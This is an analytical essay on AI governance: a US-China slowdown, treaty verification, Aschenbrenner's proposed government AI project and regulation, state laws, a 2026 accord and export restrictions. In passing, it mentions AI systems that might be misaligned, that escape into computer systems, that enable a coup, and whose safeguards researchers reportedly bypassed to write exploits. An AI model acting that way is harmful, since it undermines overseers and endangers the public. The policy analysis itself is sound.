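The AI Futures Project thinks safety needs many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead allows, so Lifland concludes that America probably needs China's cooperation. Amodei's proposals would produce a much shorter slowdown. One proposal is to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Lifland estimates that such a rule, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

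Lifland proposes pausing first and resuming only if talks fail. The obvious objection is that China could drag out the talks while it caught up. The START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, and a complete halt might use up America's lead in six months. Lifland's plan therefore needs a quick agreement, or at least an early sign that China is slowing down too.

One deal Lifland has in mind already exists as a draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four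 times the limit.

To enforce this, governments would use sales records, power consumption, spying and whistleblowers to locate the world's existing AI chips, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips there. A cluster just under the limit would take two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations.

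The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the legal limit could achieve what once took 27 times as much computing power. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Inspectors would interview them and check monitored training runs for unapproved methods. America and China could each veto the main decisions, and would keep gathering their own intelligence about each other. The members would respond to a country that built superintelligence anyway with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

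Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist, that America would give up its technological lead, and that a country could break out of the agreement quickly because it would still have its chips. If members dismantled the chips and factories instead, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they rely on inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules.

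### Catching a cheater in time

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says inspectors could look for secret data centers using satellite and infrared images, information from suppliers and visits to suspicious sites, but warns that they would struggle to find a well-hidden one, such as one underwater. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that spreading training over many sites could make verification much harder, and that the verification methods need a lot of time for testing. A government could start testing them by hiding a cluster on its own territory and asking inspectors to find it.

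Even good inspectors have to find cheating early enough. Gan considers a country that starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because progress slows as the gap closes and there is less to copy. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later also runs faster. One that started after two years could catch up in 5.7 months, even though the visible gap hadn't changed. Deterring cheating would therefore take more and more monitoring, which after about 19 months would cost more than the agreement was worth to the two countries. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it could never start if monitoring cost twice as much.

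These dates come from assumptions that Gan chose for illustration, so they aren't predictions of how long a real treaty would last. But they suggest that limiting the production of new chips in a treaty would probably help a lot, since the warning time shrinks as computing power grows.

Gan's model also makes Aschenbrenner's argument more precise. At the original monitoring cost, an agreement between two equal countries never works if a six-month lead is decisive, but it can last about a year if it takes a 12-month lead. If monitoring costs half as much, Gan's formula allows an agreement of about 11 months even when a six-month lead is decisive. So Aschenbrenner is right to worry about a technology in which a short lead is decisive, but he is too quick to conclude that no agreement could work.

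Gan's model is too favorable to a treaty in one respect. At the start, the least monitoring that deters cheating would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. A government that feared for its survival would probably want much better odds. A 90% chance would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the example.

### What Beijing and Washington would accept

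Chinese commentators were suspicious when American executives called for slower AI development in September 2026. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report for the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes experts who saw both sides of the American debate as trying to hold China back. One of them, Ma Jihua, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". A Foreign Ministry spokesperson also complained of fear-mongering.

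State media mainly report what Beijing wants people to hear, but the suspicion has some basis. Amodei had asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China along with the slowdown. These controls help America stay ahead, but they also make it easier for China to see a slowdown as a trick.

Mowshowitz wrote in 2024 that American unwillingness was more likely than Chinese unwillingness to make cooperation impossible. The American reaction in 2026 fits this fairly well. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, report that President Trump had shown no interest in pacing. Beijing had dismissed a proposal, but it came from American companies rather than the American government.

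Leicht and Singer think China's position could change if its own companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their models. Beijing could show this by slowing its labs for safety reasons, declaring its largest data centers or letting foreign inspectors into one. If America offered to open its own data centers on the same terms and China still refused, its refusal would be much better evidence for Aschenbrenner's view than anything Beijing has said so far.

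## Whether ordinary regulation can handle superintelligence

Without a pause or an early treaty, American law would have to keep AI development safe, and Aschenbrenner doesn't think ordinary regulation can do that. In *IV. The Project*, his essay on the government's role, he lists the usual proposals: licenses for frontier AI systems, safety standards, and a public cloud with a few hundred million dollars' worth of computing power for academics. He calls them well-intentioned but a "category error", because he expects superintelligence to be a weapon that the government has to command, not an industry for it to supervise. He compares letting a San Francisco startup build it to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

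The charge applies better to the academic cloud than to licensing. The United States licenses private companies to run nuclear reactors, and officials can refuse a license. Aschenbrenner would answer that no private company may own a finished nuclear weapon, so the dispute depends largely on whether superintelligence is more like a reactor or a bomb.

### Rules during an intelligence explosion

His argument about speed doesn't depend on that comparison. He accepts that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops slowly. But he expects an intelligence explosion to bring "an insane year" in which the situation changes every week and people have to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. He told Patel that people usually discuss safety regulation as years of bureaucracy and expert consensus at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but he thinks managing an intelligence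 explosion will be more like fighting a war.

Aschenbrenner imagines that tests of whether the latest system is aligned come back ambiguous, with some signs that the next generation might go wrong. The people in charge could delay the next training run by three months to find out more. They then learn from intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead with its own intelligence explosion. They have to weigh the risk that China gets to superintelligence first against the risk of building something they can't control. He thinks a safety standard from two years earlier would be of little help with that decision.

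This is a good argument against relying on detailed technical standards, but a weaker one against regulation in general. Regulators can take years to write a rule, but they can use a power they already have within a day. In January 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 Boeing 737 Max 9 airliners the day after a panel blew out of one in flight. An AI regulator with similar powers and access to the intelligence on China could order a three-month delay as quickly as a general could. The regulator might decide badly, but the general would have the same ambiguous evidence. Aschenbrenner says he isn't confident that a government project would be competent either.

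The regulator's bigger problem would be a lack of knowledge. Engineers know how to check that a fuselage is sound, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligence is aligned, and the people who understand the system best would work for companies that want to win. A joint project would put those people in the same organization as the intelligence analysts and the officials who can order a delay. That is an advantage, though it comes more from how the project is organized than from its speed.

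Aschenbrenner sees some use for current safety regulation and for companies' responsible scaling policies, in which they promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. He told Patel that both can give warning that an intelligence explosion is close.

The rules Aschenbrenner wants to cut are mostly about construction. Elsewhere in *Situational Awareness*, he complains that permitting, utility regulation and environmental review can stretch power projects from a few years to a decade or more. He also blames climate commitments for holding back natural gas, which he considers the fastest way to power large clusters. He wants broad deregulation so that companies build the clusters in America. If Congress took only this part of his advice, America would get the clusters sooner but without The Project, which he expects to make them safe.

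### What The Project would look like

Aschenbrenner says The Project doesn't have to mean literal nationalization, though it might. He imagines a joint venture between the cloud companies, the AI labs and the government, with the labs in roughly the position of defense contractors like Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The labs would merge their efforts "more-or-less 'voluntarily'", and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

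A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, where they would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The government would also protect the data centers from attack. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone makes The Project necessary, because a private company probably couldn't stop China from stealing its model weights if Chinese intelligence made that its top priority.

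Under Aschenbrenner's plan, government officials would take over the chain of command from chief executives and nonprofit boards. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials, because he doesn't want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even Vice President Truman didn't know about. He would also bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies. His model is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. The allies would contribute talent and chips, and would have some say over how America used the result. Once the most dangerous period was over, companies would be free to develop civilian uses, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

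Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast that the government will step in once it understands what the labs are building. But he also calls The Project "the only sane" option and wants it to start early, so he is recommending it too. The forecast could be right even if the recommendation is bad, since the government might take over the labs and run them incompetently. The Project might also be a good idea that never happens, in which case people would still need some way to control the labs, and regulation might be the best one left.

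### Patel's case for private companies

Patel would rather leave AI in private hands, with the government requiring better security. He asked what the point of beating China was if America had to put its most important technology under top-down government control to do it. Aschenbrenner answered that private control would mean control by two or three companies, and that one with a six-month lead might be able to overthrow the government.

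Patel replied that a president with superintelligence could do the same, and named Donald Trump as the most likely president in 2025. Aschenbrenner pointed out that the American military could already kill every civilian in the country, yet laws, courts and the duty to refuse unlawful orders have restrained it for more than 200 years. He said developers could train the AIs to follow the Constitution in the same way. Patel found this record less reassuring, because American institutions have nearly broken several times and dictatorship is the historical norm.

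Training AIs to refuse unlawful orders is a good idea, but it works only if alignment succeeds and the president can't have the refusals trained out. Unlike soldiers, a million copies of one model would probably all respond to an order the same way. Somebody outside the president's control would therefore have to inspect the models.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but describes what would make one safer. Its proposals are very close to licensing, except that the government would be licensing its own project. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage.

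Patel also asked whether The Project would end up with the slow bureaucracy that Aschenbrenner dislikes in regulation. Aschenbrenner didn't really answer, but he could have pointed to a precedent that Hastings-Woodhouse discusses. In 1959, the government set up a system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House that cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one within a year. Officials can make a bureaucracy fast by designing it for speed, but they can do the same for a regulator.

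Patel also objected that nationalization is hard to reverse, so it would be better to wait for evidence that an intelligence explosion is coming. Aschenbrenner said that he didn't expect the government to nationalize anything while the situation was unclear, and that it would more likely act too late, as it did with Covid. This is close to Patel's view, but it doesn't fit well with Aschenbrenner's wish for a couple of years to improve security and merge the labs. That probably means starting before the evidence Patel wants to wait for has arrived.

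When Patel asked about a world without China, Aschenbrenner conceded that if AGI had arrived in 2005, when America had no serious rival, there would have been "more scope for less government involvement". The government would still have had to keep the technology from Russia, Iran and North Korea. But a chief executive with superintelligence could have overthrown the government in 2005 too, so Aschenbrenner's case for The Project seems to depend more on China than on his fear of private coups. Someone who doubts his account of the race with China has much less reason to want The Project.

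When Patel asked why companies that already had superintelligence and robot factories would bother trading with people who had neither, Aschenbrenner said, "I don't know. That'll be rough."

Patel preferred that several companies keep competing, but that they talk to the president's national security adviser before starting the next big training run. The government would also help with their security. That would give it a lot of influence without merging the companies.

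### Control without ownership

In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of policy levers that the government could use to control AI labs. It could monitor their daily operations, limit large-scale research, restrict who their customers are, vet employees, classify research, demand better cybersecurity or buy shares. They expect the government to use more of these levers as its security concerns grow, until regulation is hard to distinguish from nationalization. It would take over the labs completely only as a last resort.

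Cheng and Katzke think total nationalization is unlikely because Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than a trillion dollars and have built their long-term plans around AI. Taking their labs would wipe out much of the companies' value and provoke huge legal and political resistance. Akash, a reader commenting on the essay, objected that the government would get around these obstacles if it became alarmed enough about superintelligence. Cheng and Katzke replied that the government doesn't need to own a lab to control what it cares about. It could control military uses and keep the technology from China while leaving most commercial uses alone.

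Like Aschenbrenner, they present this as a forecast, not a recommendation. They also make his view sound more extreme than it is, since the joint venture with defense contractors that he describes isn't total nationalization. The main difference is that he expects the labs to merge, while they expect the companies to stay separate under increasing government control. Their version would be less disruptive, and it could deal with theft and foreign access. But the companies would still race each other, which Aschenbrenner thinks would push them to go through the intelligence explosion without enough care. To prevent that, at least one of the levers would have to slow all the labs at once.

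### State laws and the White House Accord

New state laws are the closest US equivalent of the regulation Aschenbrenner criticizes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and generally gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

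Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to make a decade's progress in a year. At that rate, AI would make five months of ordinary progress before California's reporting deadline, one month before New York's, and ten years between one Illinois audit and the next. Requirements to publish, report and audit also don't stop a dangerous training run. These laws could help officials notice the start of an intelligence explosion, which is the use Aschenbrenner sees for such rules, but they would be far too slow to manage one.

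OpenAI seems comfortable with the three states' rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write them into federal law and then bar states from making their own. A company that expected these rules to slow it down much would be less likely to want them nationwide, although it would also gain from having one set of rules instead of many.

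The federal government has preferred voluntary promises. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

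The accord had no dates until December 3. The companies then agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. The controls should, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord is therefore even weaker than the regulation Aschenbrenner considers inadequate. It resembles The Project in one way, since the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that oversees the accord.

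### The June 2026 restrictions

The government moved much faster in June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it took the models offline for everyone. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

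According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company reportedly prompted the order by telling senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and ended the order completely on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

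OpenAI's case was less clear. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and an executive order from earlier that month had asked for a voluntary system for giving the government up to 30 days of early access. OpenAI released the model more widely in July, after more government testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that OpenAI had needed permission and pointed out that the June order rules out mandatory federal licensing.

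These events count against Aschenbrenner's claim that regulation must be slow. The Commerce Department used a 2018 export-control law, and doing so took 90 minutes. The law did not mention Fable or Mythos specifically, but it gave officials a broad power they could try to apply to a new danger. The events also fit Cheng and Katzke's forecast, since the government took control of who could use the models without taking over the company.

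But the order also shows what can go wrong when officials act this fast. They demanded something Anthropic couldn't do in time, and American users lost access along with the foreign ones. Mayer Brown doubts that the law covers remote access to a model, because the department had long said that using software over the internet wasn't an export. An Anthropic customer sued. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. In June the harm from a mistake was a few weeks without two models, but in an intelligence explosion it could be much greater.

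The restrictions also dealt mainly with who could use finished models. The decision Aschenbrenner considers hardest is whether to train the next model, and an export order wouldn't stop a lab's American researchers from training it.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposals do deal with training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. The law would also impose the 60-to-90-day wait before a much stronger model helps build its successor.

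At its longest, this delay matches the three months in Aschenbrenner's example. He would leave the decision to the people in charge at the time, while Amodei would put the delay into law beforehand. With a fixed wait, no lab falls behind its American rivals by being careful, and officials don't have to prove that a particular model is dangerous before anyone slows down. But a fixed wait doesn't adapt to events. If China stole the weights on day ten, the president would probably want to cut the wait short, and Congress could allow that. The fixed wait would then apply in ordinary cases, while emergencies would still depend on the kind of judgment Aschenbrenner describes.

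Amodei's plan is regulation with some of the powers of The Project, and it comes close to what Patel wanted. It also answers much of Aschenbrenner's complaint about speed, because the evaluators would already be inside the labs when something went wrong. It does less about espionage, which he considers reason enough for The Project. The plan's chances in Washington look poor for now. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture". Congress could still pass such a law despite the June order against mandatory licensing, but it would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

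### The 2027/28 date

Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, so his prediction hasn't failed yet. He expected Washington to grow more worried around 2026 or 2027, after frightening demonstrations such as AI hacking critical systems by itself. The June order fits this fairly well, because officials acted out of fear of what a model could do in cyberattacks. OpenAI's "voluntary" restrictions also look a lot like the half-voluntary cooperation he described. Earlier in the year, the War Department had clashed with Anthropic over military uses of AI, which brought nationalization into public debate, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*.

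The central parts of The Project are still missing. The labs haven't merged or moved their researchers to a secure site, and Congress hasn't put trillions of dollars into a joint effort. The government lifted its June restrictions within weeks and went back to voluntary agreements. Soon after the essays came out, Leicht argued in *Three Notes on ‘Situational Awareness’* that a decisive and timely government response was implausible, and so far his view looks closer to the truth than Aschenbrenner's. Cheng and Katzke's forecast of gradually increasing government control has been more accurate than either, though control has also loosened at times.

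Aschenbrenner could reply that he always expected the government to be late. Congress spent trillions on Covid only weeks after most officials had been ignoring it, and he expects a similarly late and sudden response to AI. He may be right, but then government inaction before the end of 2028 is hardly evidence against him. A late response would also make rules more important in the meantime, because if The Project starts only after the intelligence explosion has begun, the government will at first have only the powers Congress has already given regulators.
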